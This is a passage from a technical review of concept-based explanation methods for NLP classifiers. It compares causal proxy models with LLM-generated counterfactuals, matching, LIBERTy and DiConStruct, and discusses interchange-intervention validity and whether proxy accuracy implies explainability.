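The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. The "best earlier" scores come from Abraham and colleagues' comparison. The team that proposed causal proxy models trained and scored all the proxies in the table, and four of its five members had helped to create CEBaB. Their knowledge of the benchmark probably made the experiments more careful, but the method and its test were not developed independently. A comparison by another group, on a dataset that neither team built, would be more informative than further runs on CEBaB.

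## How do proxies compare with generating or matching counterfactual texts?

A proxy predicts N's output on a text that nobody has written. The direct alternative is to have a language model write that text, for example by editing a review so that the service is bad. The experimenter then runs N on the edited review and subtracts N's output on the original. On CEBaB this works about as well as a proxy, and it doesn't require a new network for each N.

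### Rewriting the review with GPT-3

Wu and colleagues included this method in their own comparison, using GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{GPT-3}}(x;\, C_i \leftarrow c') = \mathcal{N}\big(\text{GPT-3}(x;\, C_i \leftarrow c')\big) - \mathcal{N}(x)$$

GPT-3's prompt contains the same kinds of pairs that the proxies learn from. With human edits in the prompt, its L2 error is 0.48 for RoBERTa and 0.43 for GPT-2, each 0.02 higher than the input-based proxy's. For the LSTM, its error is 0.49, compared with 0.52 for the input-based proxy and 0.54 for the hidden-state proxy, and GPT-3 also has lower error than both proxies on the other two distances.

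The LSTM result may be due to the proxy having the same architecture as N. The LSTM's proxy has to identify which words concern the service, and an LSTM has a limited ability to interpret text. When GPT-3 rewrites the review instead, it identifies those words equally well whatever N is, and N only has to rate the result. A person can also read the rewritten review to check whether it makes the right change, whereas a proxy produces no text to check.

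GPT-3 does much worse with sampled pairs in the prompt. Its L2 error for the LSTM rises to 0.76, against 0.66 and 0.64 for the proxies, and its cosine distance of 0.57 is no better than a random review's. The two reviews in a sampled pair come from different diners, so the prompt probably leads GPT-3 to write a different review instead of editing the original. Unlike a proxy, which can average over thousands of such pairs, a prompt has room for only a few.

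### Better generators, and matching

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) developed the approach further in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. Their prompts name the concept to change and the other concepts to hold fixed. They tried ChatGPT with no examples, ChatGPT with three examples, and T5, a much smaller model that they trained on CEBaB's human edits.

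They also tried matching, which looks for an existing review to stand in for the counterfactual. The simplest version picks one with the right concept labels, as in Wu and colleagues' sampled pairs. Their own version trains an encoder, a network that turns each review into a list of numbers, so that good stand-ins end up close to the original. For each training review, the encoder learns to rank four kinds of text from nearest to farthest:

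1. ChatGPT's rewrite with the intended change
2. a real review whose other concepts match
3. a rewrite that changes the wrong concept
4. a real review whose other concepts don't match

To explain a new review, the experimenter takes the nearest candidate with the requested value, runs N on it and subtracts N's output for the original review. The table shows L2 errors on CEBaB when each method uses one text and when it averages N's outputs over ten texts.

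| Method | BERT, 1 text | BERT, 10 texts | RoBERTa, 1 text | RoBERTa, 10 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Random review with the requested value | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

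The generators' errors look similar to or lower than those of proxies trained on human edits (0.45 to 0.47 for these two architectures), but the numbers come from different experiments. Gat and colleagues didn't test any proxies. They trained their own versions of N and averaged over 24 kinds of change instead of over pairs. Even the error for a random review differs, at 0.96 for BERT in their setup and 0.84 in Wu and colleagues'.

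Averaging over ten texts helps every method, because the errors of single texts partly cancel. A proxy already averages over possible edits in a single run. Matching is limited mainly by its candidates, which here are half of CEBaB's small exclusive training set. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the candidates, the average error over all models and distances fell from 0.52 to 0.09. This setting is unrealistic, but it shows that the encoder can select a good match when the candidates include one.

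### Speed and the need to retrain

Matching is much faster than generation. For one review, it takes 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.84 for T5 and about 2.5 for ChatGPT. For 100 reviews, it takes 0.27 seconds, compared with 84 and about 250. Gat and colleagues base their figure of up to 1,000 times faster on the times for 100 reviews. The generators' times for 100 reviews are 100 times those for one, so the comparison is between matching reviews in a batch and rewriting them one at a time. Running T5 in batches would narrow the gap.

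Gat and colleagues acknowledge that causal proxy models are effective, but consider it a major disadvantage that a separate proxy must be trained for each explained model. A rewritten review doesn't depend on the model being explained, so someone choosing among ten classifiers can write the edits once and run all ten on them, instead of training ten proxies.

Their T5 result strengthens the objection, because the human edits that could train a proxy for one model can instead train a rewriter that works for every model. Prompting ChatGPT with examples takes even fewer human edits, only 12 in total, with three for each concept.

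### Order-faithfulness

Gat and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using counterfactuals. They call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks concept changes in the same order as their true average effects. For a method $S$, a model $f$ and two changes, $c_1 \to c_1'$ in concept $C_1$ and $c_2 \to c_2'$ in concept $C_2$, this means

$$\mathbb{E}[S(f, C_1, c_1, c_1')] > \mathbb{E}[S(f, C_2, c_2, c_2')] \iff \text{CaCE}_f(C_1, c_1, c_1') > \text{CaCE}_f(C_2, c_2, c_2')$$

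The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the model's average output when an intervention sets the concept to its new value in every case, minus the average when an intervention sets it to its old value. Both averages are taken over datasets drawn from the same source.

They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. They also prove that any method using only observed texts, the model's outputs on them and the value of the concept in question gets the order wrong in some slightly different situation.

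The positive half of the theorem depends on a strong assumption. Gat and colleagues define an approximate counterfactual as a text on which the model's output equals its output on the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero. Because these errors cancel on average, the method's expected answer equals the CaCE, so the order of the effects must be right. A rewriter that always made complaints too harsh would violate the assumption, so the theorem would not cover it.

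A made-up example shows how the negative half works. Suppose better service raises a model's rating by 1.5 stars on average and better food raises it by 1. Now take a second model that also adds a star when the service is bad and subtracts a star when the restaurant is understaffed. If service is bad exactly when a restaurant is understaffed, the two adjustments cancel on every real review, so the models look identical. But if the service improves while the restaurant stays understaffed, the second model loses the added star and keeps the subtracted one. Its service effect is only half a star, less than that of food. (The printed proof has the two signs reversed, which would make the effect larger, but swapping them fixes it.)

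A trained proxy doesn't strictly fit the definition, because it supplies an output and no text. But the proof uses only outputs, so it would also cover a proxy whose errors averaged zero for every change. Training doesn't guarantee this, and the smoothed loss can introduce a bias. Suppose there are two classes and two equally likely edits, and N would give the first class a probability of 0.99 after one edit and 0.50 after the other. The average is 0.745, but the prediction that minimises the loss at a temperature of 2 is about 0.85.

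A proxy trained on sampled pairs uses only real reviews, N's outputs and concept labels, all of which would be the same for both models in the example. It would therefore give the same explanation for both, and be wrong about one. Gat and colleagues' own matching method has the same problem, and it satisfies their assumption only if there is no hidden cause like understaffing. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer matching to proxies trained on sampled pairs.

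Order-faithfulness is also a modest requirement. A method that ignored the review and always gave the correct average effect would meet it, although it would explain individual reviews badly.

### LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a known causal model

CEBaB's reference texts are human edits, so a method can score well by imitating human editors. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark whose counterfactuals come from an explicit causal model. Equations set each concept's value from its causes and random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text from those values, a persona and a template, with its settings fixed so that the same input should give the same text. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recomputes the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write a new text, keeping the noise, persona and template the same.

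One pair shows how a change spreads. A nurse called James works in a psychiatric department. In the causal model, the department depends on gender (0 for female, 1 for male) and race (0 for James):

$$\text{department} = \text{round}(0.5 \cdot \text{gender} + 0.4 \cdot \text{race} + 0.4 + \text{noise})$$

If the noise is 0.7, the result for James is 1.6, which rounds to 2, the code for the psychiatric department. Changing the gender to female lowers the result to 1.1, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. The counterfactual text therefore differs from the original in both gender and department. In CEBaB, by contrast, editors change one concept and leave the others unchanged.

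The benchmark has three datasets.

| Dataset | Text | The explained model predicts | Test pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | Whether the nurse will experience violence | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | The disease | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | The applicant's quality | 998 | 313 |

Toker and colleagues explained five models: DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5, which they trained on the task, and Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, which they used without further training. They tested eight explanation methods, which were rewriting with Gemini 1.5 Pro, five kinds of matching, LEACE (which erases a concept from a model's hidden states) and ConceptSHAP (which scores a concept's importance over a whole dataset). None is a causal proxy model, although the paper cites Wu and colleagues' work.

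For individual texts, they report an error that averages the three CEBaB distances, and an order score. Given two changes to the same text, the order score measures how often the method and the reference agree on which change raises each output more. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error, all models | Order score, all models | Error, DeBERTa-v3 | Error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
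| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Rewriting with Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | not tested |

Rewriting clearly beat matching on CEBaB, but on the benchmark by Toker and colleagues it does worse than every kind of matching, and its order score is about what guessing would give. They think rewriting did well on CEBaB because language models edit text much as people do. Rewriting on their benchmark requires knowing that changing a nurse's gender can change her department, and Gemini was not given the equations.

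The benchmark may have the opposite bias, though. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the candidates for matching, while Gemini made the edits for the rewrites. GPT-4o also wrote each counterfactual from scratch, so it changed some wording that has little to do with the concept, such as dropping James's name from the counterfactual interview. The benchmark counts these changes as part of the true effect, but a careful editor wouldn't make them.

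The choice of prompt may also have hurt rewriting slightly. Toker and colleagues used a prompt that holds a concept's causes fixed and lets its consequences vary, and they describe it as the best of four. In their trial on the CV data, however, it had an error of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for a prompt that held all other concepts fixed. The difference is too small to change the ranking.

The winning method's encoder is a DeBERTa network trained on the same task as the explained models, so it probably represents texts much as the explained DeBERTa-v3 does. The method's error is 0.16 for DeBERTa-v3 but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where it is only slightly lower than the errors of the other matching methods. This suggests that a second network similar to N can help explain N, which is also the idea behind a proxy.

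It is hard to predict how well a proxy would do on LIBERTy. The training data contain no counterfactual pairs, so a proxy would have to learn from sampled pairs or from rewrites. Each dataset has only about 500 texts for training explanation methods, and the seven concepts in the nurse interviews allow 3,456 combinations of values, compared with 81 in CEBaB. Few texts would therefore match on all the concepts but one. Matching on all the others would also be incorrect, because the benchmark measures the total effect of a change, including its effects through other concepts.

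### DiConStruct: a surrogate that is a causal model

A proxy does not explicitly represent how concepts affect one another. Like a proxy, *DiConStruct*, by Moreira and colleagues, is a second network trained to imitate a model, but it passes its prediction through an explicit causal graph of named concepts. In their illustration, the model predicts cardiac arrest, and smoking affects the prediction through cholesterol and weight.

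One part of the network reads the input and produces a number $u_k$ for each concept, which stands for whatever affects that concept from outside the graph. The network then works through the graph, starting with the concepts that have no causes in it. In the simpler of the two versions, the estimate for concept $k$ is

$$\hat{c}_k = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sigma^{-1}(u_k) + \sum_{j} w_{j,k}\, \sigma^{-1}(\hat{c}_j)\Big)$$

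where the sum runs over the concept's causes, $b_k$ and $w_{j,k}$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A similar equation predicts the explained model's score. To ask what the model would do if a concept were absent, the experimenter sets that concept to 0 and recomputes the score. Each $w_{j,k}$ shows how strongly one concept affects another, which no single weight in a causal proxy does.

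DiConStruct needs no counterfactual pairs, and Moreira and colleagues applied it to 11,788 bird photographs and about 5.5 million online purchases. It needs concept labels and a causal graph, which an expert can draw or an algorithm can estimate from data. The concepts also have to account for everything that affects the model's score. If a graph for restaurant reviews left out prices, the explanation would have to omit the effect of a price complaint on N's score or assign it to another concept, whereas a proxy can use any words in the review.

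A larger drawback is that the counterfactual answers are untested. Moreira and colleagues measure how closely the surrogate's score matches the model's on real inputs, and report a closer match than other concept-based methods achieve. They don't measure whether its counterfactual answers match the model's behaviour on changed inputs. Agreement on real inputs is also easier in the second version of DiConStruct, which receives the model's actual score as an input when it computes the weights. And because the surrogate learns only from observed data, its answers depend on the graph being right and on there being no hidden common causes. Moreira and colleagues explicitly require that there be no hidden common causes, and add a loss that pushes the numbers $u_k$ towards independence.

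### When a proxy is worth training

| Method | Needed in advance | Needed for each change | If N changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal proxy | Counterfactual pairs, N's outputs, training | One run of P | Retrain P |
| Language-model rewriting | A prompt, or human edits to train a rewriter | One rewrite, one run of N | Run N again on the same rewrites |
| Matching with a trained encoder | Labelled candidates, rewrites, training | A search and N's output on the match | Run N again on the candidates |
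| DiConStruct | Concept labels, a causal graph, training | Recomputing the graph | Retrain the surrogate |

A proxy makes the most sense when someone has many questions about one model that will stay the same. Running P costs about as much as running N on a rewrite, so the proxy saves the time spent writing. If training one proxy takes $F$ seconds and writing one rewrite takes $g$ seconds, proxies for $m$ models take less time than rewriting once the number of rewrites exceeds

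$$q = \frac{mF}{g}$$

If training a proxy takes an hour and ChatGPT takes 2.45 seconds per rewrite, a proxy for one model saves time after about 1,470 rewrites, or 184 reviews with eight possible changes each. For ten models, proxies save time only after about 14,700 rewrites, because the models can share rewrites but each needs its own proxy. These figures exclude the time needed to create the training pairs, which can be much longer if people have to write them.

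A proxy also avoids calling a language model for each explanation, which matters if the explanation must be immediate or privacy rules forbid sending the text to an outside company. Running T5 locally solves the privacy problem, and matching solves both the privacy and speed problems. On CEBaB, though, matching has much higher errors than proxies trained on human edits, as far as separate experiments can be compared. Wu and colleagues suggest using GPT-3 to help produce counterfactual data. The language model would then be used only for training, but the proxy would learn any mistakes in the rewrites.

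The remaining reason to train a proxy is to study internal states. Rewriting and matching show how N's output changes, but not how a network might represent the verdict on service. A hidden-state proxy represents that verdict in a specific place, but that place is in P, not N.

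## Which design is easier to interpret?

The hidden-state design lets a user inspect more than the input-based design does, but there is little published evidence that this helps. The evidence is mainly one example sentence and one test on BERT, and both concern the proxy, P, rather than the explained model, N.

The two designs have similar errors on CEBaB, so Wu and colleagues compare them on other grounds. They suggest that the hidden-state proxy may be preferable because it holds each concept in a known place, which in their view makes its behaviour on a particular review very easy to explain.

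### What a user can do with each design

Suppose a restaurant owner wants to know why N gave a review three stars. With either design, she can estimate how N's rating would have changed if the service had been good, for example that it would have been about one star higher. But she can't tell from the estimate which words P identified as the complaint about service, or whether it identified one at all.

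The hidden-state proxy lets her check both. She can apply the probe used in P's training to the service site to see which verdict is encoded there. If the review reads "The service was so quick that we only missed half the play" and the probe gives a positive verdict, P has probably encoded the sarcasm as praise. She can then measure which words influenced the site, and overwrite the site to see how much it affects the rating.

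An analyst could do some of this with the input-based proxy too. She could train a probe on the trained proxy's hidden states, although the probe might find information that the proxy doesn't use. She could also compare each word's influence on the rating with and without the token "set service to positive". Wu and colleagues did not try this, so they don't directly compare what the two designs reveal about individual words.

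### Measuring a word's influence through one site

Wu and colleagues adapt Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method, to trace the words. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly, but it can mislead on its own. For example, a network's score for a good rating may rise with praise and then level off. If a review is already full of praise, making "delicious" slightly stronger doesn't change the score, so the word's gradient is zero even though it helped raise the score.

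Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a blank input $x'$, made of padding tokens, and moving in small steps to the real review $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{P}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x_j$ is one of the numbers that represent a word, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the blank input) to 1 (the review). Wu and colleagues use 50 steps and add up the results for a word's numbers to get its attribution. The attributions of all the words add up to the difference between P's output on the review and its output on the blank input.

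The concept-restricted version counts only the influence that passes through one concept's site. It replaces the gradient in the formula with

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{P}}{\partial H^{C}} \cdot \frac{\partial H^{C}}{\partial x_j}$$

where $H^C$ is the site for concept $C$. The second factor measures how the word changes the site, and the first measures how the site changes the output. In BERT each factor is a list of 192 numbers, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products.

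A very small network shows what this separates. Suppose it stores one number for service and one for food, and adds them to get its output:

$$\text{service} = 0.8 \cdot \text{friendly} + 0.3 \cdot \text{delicious}, \qquad \text{food} = 0.9 \cdot \text{delicious}$$

Each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Ordinary Integrated Gradients gives "delicious" an attribution of 1.2. The restricted version splits this into 0.9 through the food site and 0.3 through the service site. The 0.3 is accurate for this network, because its service number does depend on a word about food. A surprising attribution can therefore reveal a fault in the localisation.

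In the GPT-2 proxy, a word's four restricted attributions should add up to its ordinary attribution, because all of its influence passes through the sites. In the BERT and RoBERTa proxies, the restricted attributions leave out any influence that bypasses the sites.

### One sentence about a mixed evening

Wu and colleagues apply the method to one sentence, which says that the music was too loud and the decorations were tasteless, but the waiters were friendly and the pasta was delicious. They measure how much each word contributes to a positive or very positive rating. N and all the proxies they compare predict a neutral rating.

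They report attributions for individual words and a score for each site. They don't define the score, but it appears to be the total attribution through the site. A positive score means the site pushes the rating up.

| Network | Ambiance | Food | Noise | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, using the same slices | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Proxy trained without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}}$ | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
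| Proxy trained without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Multi}}$ | −0.24 | +1.11 | −0.98 | +1.16 |
| Full hidden-state proxy | −0.61 | −0.88 | −1.34 | +1.75 |

The paper's main text shows the first three rows. In the proxy trained without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Multi}}$, the loss for the probe, the signs of all four scores match the sentence. "Loud" contributes most to the negative noise score, while "friendly" and "waiter" stand out in the positive service score. The method also counts "delicious" toward the service score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this as an error and say it could help with debugging. Reviews that praise the food often praise the service too, so P may have learned to store some information about the two together.

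N and the proxy trained without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}}$, the loss for swaps, show no such contrasts. Their scores are all positive and fairly small, even for the noise and the decorations. Wu and colleagues conclude that only training on swaps makes P represent the concepts separately. This fits their other results, in which the probe's loss alone did little to make swaps work.

### The food score changes sign

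An appendix gives the scores of the full hidden-state proxy, the version that produced the main results on CEBaB. Its food score is −0.88, although the sentence describes the pasta as delicious. A user who relied on this score would conclude that the food had lowered the rating.

One possible reason is the word "tasteless". The sentence uses it for the decorations, but reviewers also use it for food, and BERT splits it into "taste" and "less". If P stores part of the complaint about the decorations at the food site, it could outweigh the praise for the pasta. The score may also depend on using a blank input as the starting point, since the inputs between blank and real are not texts and P wasn't trained on anything like them. Wu and colleagues don't discuss the change of sign.

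The food score also varied during training. It was +0.66 after the first pass through the data, +1.54 after the second and +0.62 after the sixth, and it is −0.88 in the version Wu and colleagues selected. Over the same six passes, the service score rose from +0.05 to +2.14 and the noise score ranged from −0.24 to −1.92. Wu and colleagues describe the attributions as rather stable towards the end of training. Three of the scores do keep the same sign in all six checkpoints and the selected version, with ambiance and noise negative and service positive. But the food score differs by 1.5 between the sixth checkpoint and the selected version.

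The differences between the proxies may not come from their losses, either. The proxy without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Multi}}$ and the full proxy were trained in separate runs, and hidden-state proxies vary a good deal from run to run. Telling whether the probe's loss turned the food score negative would require scores from several runs of each proxy.

The signs are weak evidence even where they are right. The full proxy gets three of four right, and random guessing would do at least that well 31% of the time. The word attributions are better evidence, because the sentence has four clear words of praise or complaint and a method that mixed up the concepts would often rank the wrong word first. But the published colours can exaggerate the contrast, because Wu and colleagues standardise the attributions within each concept and then rescale them to run from −1 to +1. The strongest word at each site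 therefore gets a strong colour even if the site has almost no effect on the output.

The example shows that training on swaps can produce a proxy in which different words act through different sites, but not how often this happens. CEBaB would allow a larger test, because each human edit marks the words that express a concept. If a worker changes "rude" to "friendly" to make the service positive, "rude" should have a large attribution through the service site and a small one through the other three. Repeating this check for every test pair and several training runs would give an error rate for the attributions, as ICaCE-Error does for the predicted effects.

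### Removing the verdict on food

Wu and colleagues also tested whether they could remove a concept's influence on the hidden-state proxy's predictions. For every review in the test set, they replaced the values at the food site of a BERT proxy with those from a source input that doesn't mention food. The correlation between the predicted rating and the human label for food was 57.5% weaker than in N's ordinary predictions. The correlations with the other concepts also changed, and they suggest further work on reducing these side effects.

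Even a perfect proxy would produce results similar to these, because the correlations depend on how the concepts occur together in the reviews. The results therefore don't show that the localisation is little more than half complete, or that the food site also holds other concepts.

Suppose a rating depends on food and service alone, and food counts twice as much:

$$\text{rating} = 2 \cdot \text{food} + \text{service}$$

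Food and service are each +1 or −1 equally often, and their correlation is 0.3 because good restaurants tend to do both well. The rating has a correlation of 0.92 with food and 0.64 with service. If we remove the food term entirely, the rating equals the service value, so its correlation with service rises to 1. Its correlation with food falls only to 0.3, because food and service are still correlated. Perfect removal therefore weakens the food correlation by only 68% in this example, and it also changes the service correlation.

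The 57.5% could therefore reflect anything from a fairly clean site to one where overwriting leaves much of the verdict on food in place. To measure leakage directly, one could overwrite the food site twice, using values from two sources with the same food label but opposite service labels. If the site holds only the verdict on food, P should give nearly the same rating both times. Some difference would remain because two positive verdicts on food can differ in strength, so one would also need to test pairs of sources that agree on both food and service for comparison. Wu and colleagues don't report such a test.

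The test also gives no reason to prefer the hidden-state design. An input-based proxy has a token for "set food to unknown", so a user could run the same test with it.

### Do successful swaps show that a network represents a concept?

The claim about named places depends on the more general assumption that if swapping part of a hidden state has the same effect as changing a concept would, then that part represents the concept. Researchers disagree about how far this is true.

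The dispute mostly concerns networks not trained for swaps. In these networks, the assessment of service may be spread over many hidden numbers, so a researcher first looks for a better description of the hidden state by training an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the hidden numbers into an equally long list of new ones. She then swaps some of the new numbers between two inputs, converts the list back and lets the network finish its computation. Training adjusts only the map, not the network, until the swaps have the effects that her proposed algorithm predicts.

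Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, any network that solves a task can then be matched perfectly with any algorithm for it. The two most important assumptions are that the hidden state keeps all the information about the input and that every possible output can be produced by some hidden state. A flexible enough map can then turn each swapped list into a hidden state that gives the answer the algorithm requires, so the swaps succeed because of the map, whatever the network does on its own.

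In their experiments, this also happened with networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the results of swaps matched the algorithm almost perfectly, even in language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, a linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the hidden state, came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

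Sutter and colleagues point out that allowing only linear maps could miss information that networks may store in other ways, and they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They also found a limit to their own result, because the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from its training data. A map that works only on familiar names provides little evidence about how the network handles names in general.

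Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an older one in philosophy. If almost any mapping between physical states and the steps of a computation is allowed, far too many physical systems count as performing that computation. They defend causal tests, but argue that which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. On this view, failure on unfamiliar names is a reason to reject a mapping.

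In one of their examples, the problem arises in a small circuit. The circuit takes four bits, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree. A second circuit stores the result for the first pair and the final answer, but not the result for the last pair. Yet a simple reversible map recovers the missing result, because the last pair matches exactly when the two stored values agree. Whether the second circuit "represents" whether the last two bits match depends on whether we accept this map.

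### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can mislead. In their example, a language model chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a hidden number that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. Later parts of the network don't use this number, but a map can combine it with the one that controls the verb. Swapping the combination then makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

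Suppose the idle number is −2 for a man and +2 for a woman, and the verb number is −1 for any singular subject. The model writes "are" if the verb number is above zero.

| Sentence | Idle number | Verb number | Sum | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a man | −2 | −1 | −3 | is |
| About a woman | +2 | −1 | +1 | is |
| About a man, with the sum from the woman's sentence | 0 | +1 | +1 | are |

The swap changes the sum of the two numbers but not their difference, so raising the sum from −3 to +1 adds 2 to each number, which is enough to change the verb. But the unmodified model never uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". *Parasite Features* found such false features in trained models on two tasks, verb agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. The paper concludes that matching an algorithm's behaviour under swaps is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

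In an earlier exchange about a similar effect, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap can create an illusion by activating a part of the hidden state that normally has no influence. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a part isn't necessarily a problem. Atticus Geiger, one of the designers of causal proxy models, is an author of both papers.

### What changes when the site is fixed and trained

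The hidden-state proxy avoids the main objection to flexible maps because its sites are fixed slices of the hidden state, with no learned map. Sutter and colleagues tested this case as the simplest of their three kinds of map, and it generally matched the algorithm worst. A network that passes the test with fixed slices has therefore met a stricter standard than one that needs a learned map.

In the hidden-state proxy, the flexibility is instead in how P is trained, because all of P's weights can change to make the swaps work. This is acceptable for claims about P, since training changes what P really does. If overwriting the service slice reliably has the same effect as changing the service in the review, that is a fact about the trained network. The effect also holds to some extent for new reviews, because the test reviews were not used in training. But the swaps are far from perfect, and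 nobody has tested them on reviews of other businesses.

A swap could still give a false picture of how P handles ordinary reviews. P might normally get the verdict on service from other positions in the text and use the service slice only when the slice clashes strongly with them. Swaps would then work even though the slice plays no role in P's usual ratings. The training losses don't rule this out for BERT or RoBERTa. The example sentence is weak evidence against it, because the full proxy's scores through the sites range from 0.61 to 1.75 in absolute value, while N's range from 0.03 to 0.26. A proper test would be to make small changes to the slice on many ordinary reviews and check whether the rating changes.

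The objection fully applies to claims about N. Successful swaps in P don't show that N represents service separately from food, because P's training would create that separation even if N had none. Swapping the same slices in N itself worked badly. N may still represent the concepts in some other form, but to find it, a researcher would need an alignment map for N and would have to decide how flexible to make it.

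The path from "loud" through the noise site to the rating is therefore a path in P. N may compute the rating in a similar way, since P started with N's weights, but the training losses compare only the two networks' outputs. Wu and colleagues don't test whether the networks' intermediate steps are also similar.

### No test with users

How easy a design is to interpret depends partly on who uses it, but *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* reports no user study. It calls the hidden-state proxy's representations "very intuitive" based on the researchers' own reading of the example sentence.

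A study could test whether word attributions help people understand N. One group would see the effects predicted by an input-based proxy, a second would see the effects predicted by a hidden-state proxy together with its word attributions, and a third would see the hidden-state proxy's predicted effects without the attributions. All three groups would then predict how N responds to new edits. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the attributions helped, and comparing the first and third would show whether the proxies' predictions also made a difference. The attributions could also make people do worse, for example if they trusted a food score of −0.88 for a sentence that praises the pasta.

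## Does good task performance show that a proxy is more explainable?

Good task performance shows that P could replace N with little loss of accuracy, not that P explains anything. Evidence of explainability has to come from other measurements. Wu and colleagues made such measurements, but their results support a weaker conclusion than the one in their abstract.

### The claim and its best version

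Most of the proxies classify reviews about as well as the models they explain. The table shows Macro-F1 (higher is better) on the test set, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Explained model | N | Sampled pairs: input-based | Sampled pairs: hidden-state | Human edits: input-based | Human edits: hidden-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 (.01) | 0.70 (.00) | 0.67 (.02) | 0.70 (.01) | 0.69 (.01) |
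| RoBERTa | 0.70 (.00) | 0.70 (.00) | 0.69 (.01) | 0.71 (.01) | 0.71 (.00) |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 (.00) | 0.65 (.00) | 0.67 (.01) | 0.66 (.01) | 0.68 (.00) |
| LSTM | 0.60 (.01) | 0.60 (.01) | 0.56 (.00) | 0.54 (.00) | 0.59 (.01) |

Thirteen of the sixteen proxies score at most 0.01 below N, and some score higher than N. Two LSTM proxies score 0.04 and 0.06 below N, and the hidden-state BERT proxy trained on sampled pairs scores 0.03 below.

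*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* concludes in its abstract that because the best proxy performs comparably to N, it "can simply replace" N, "leading to more explainable deployed models". The body of the paper makes the more cautious claim that proxies "may be viable as replacements".

In the stronger argument behind the abstract, accuracy only removes an objection to replacing N with P. Suppose a booking website uses N to rate reviews. If P rates them equally well, the website can switch to P without giving its users worse ratings. P also has a built-in way to answer questions such as "what if the service had been good?", and the reason to switch is that its answers about itself are right. A quick reading of the abstract suggests a weaker argument, that accuracy itself makes P explainable.

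Kumar and Ahuja note in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that models with a built-in explanatory structure often perform worse than ordinary ones, because the structure limits what they can compute. A proxy that performs as well as an ordinary model would avoid this drawback, but its F1 score can't show that it is more explainable.

### Equal accuracy can hide different answers

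Suppose two classifiers each rate seven out of ten reviews correctly. The first is wrong about reviews 1 to 3 and the second about reviews 4 to 6. Both are right about reviews 7 to 10, and on the other six they give different ratings. They have the same accuracy, 70%, but agree on only 40% of the reviews. In general, two classifiers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ must agree on at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

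of the cases, provided this is above zero. If each classifier's errors were independent of the other's, two classifiers with 70% accuracy would agree on between 49% and 58% of the reviews, depending on how often they made the same mistake.

These figures are for accuracy. Macro-F1 gives a rare rating as much weight as a common one, so a Macro-F1 of 0.70 doesn't mean that a classifier is right about 70% of the reviews. The same problem applies to Macro-F1, because neither score depends on which reviews a classifier gets wrong.

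P and N probably agree far more often than the minimum, because P starts as a copy of N and the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}}$ keeps their outputs close. But Wu and colleagues don't report how often the two give the same rating, and the distillation experiments by Stanton and colleagues and by Ramesh and colleagues in the first section show that a student model can perform well and still disagree with its teacher.

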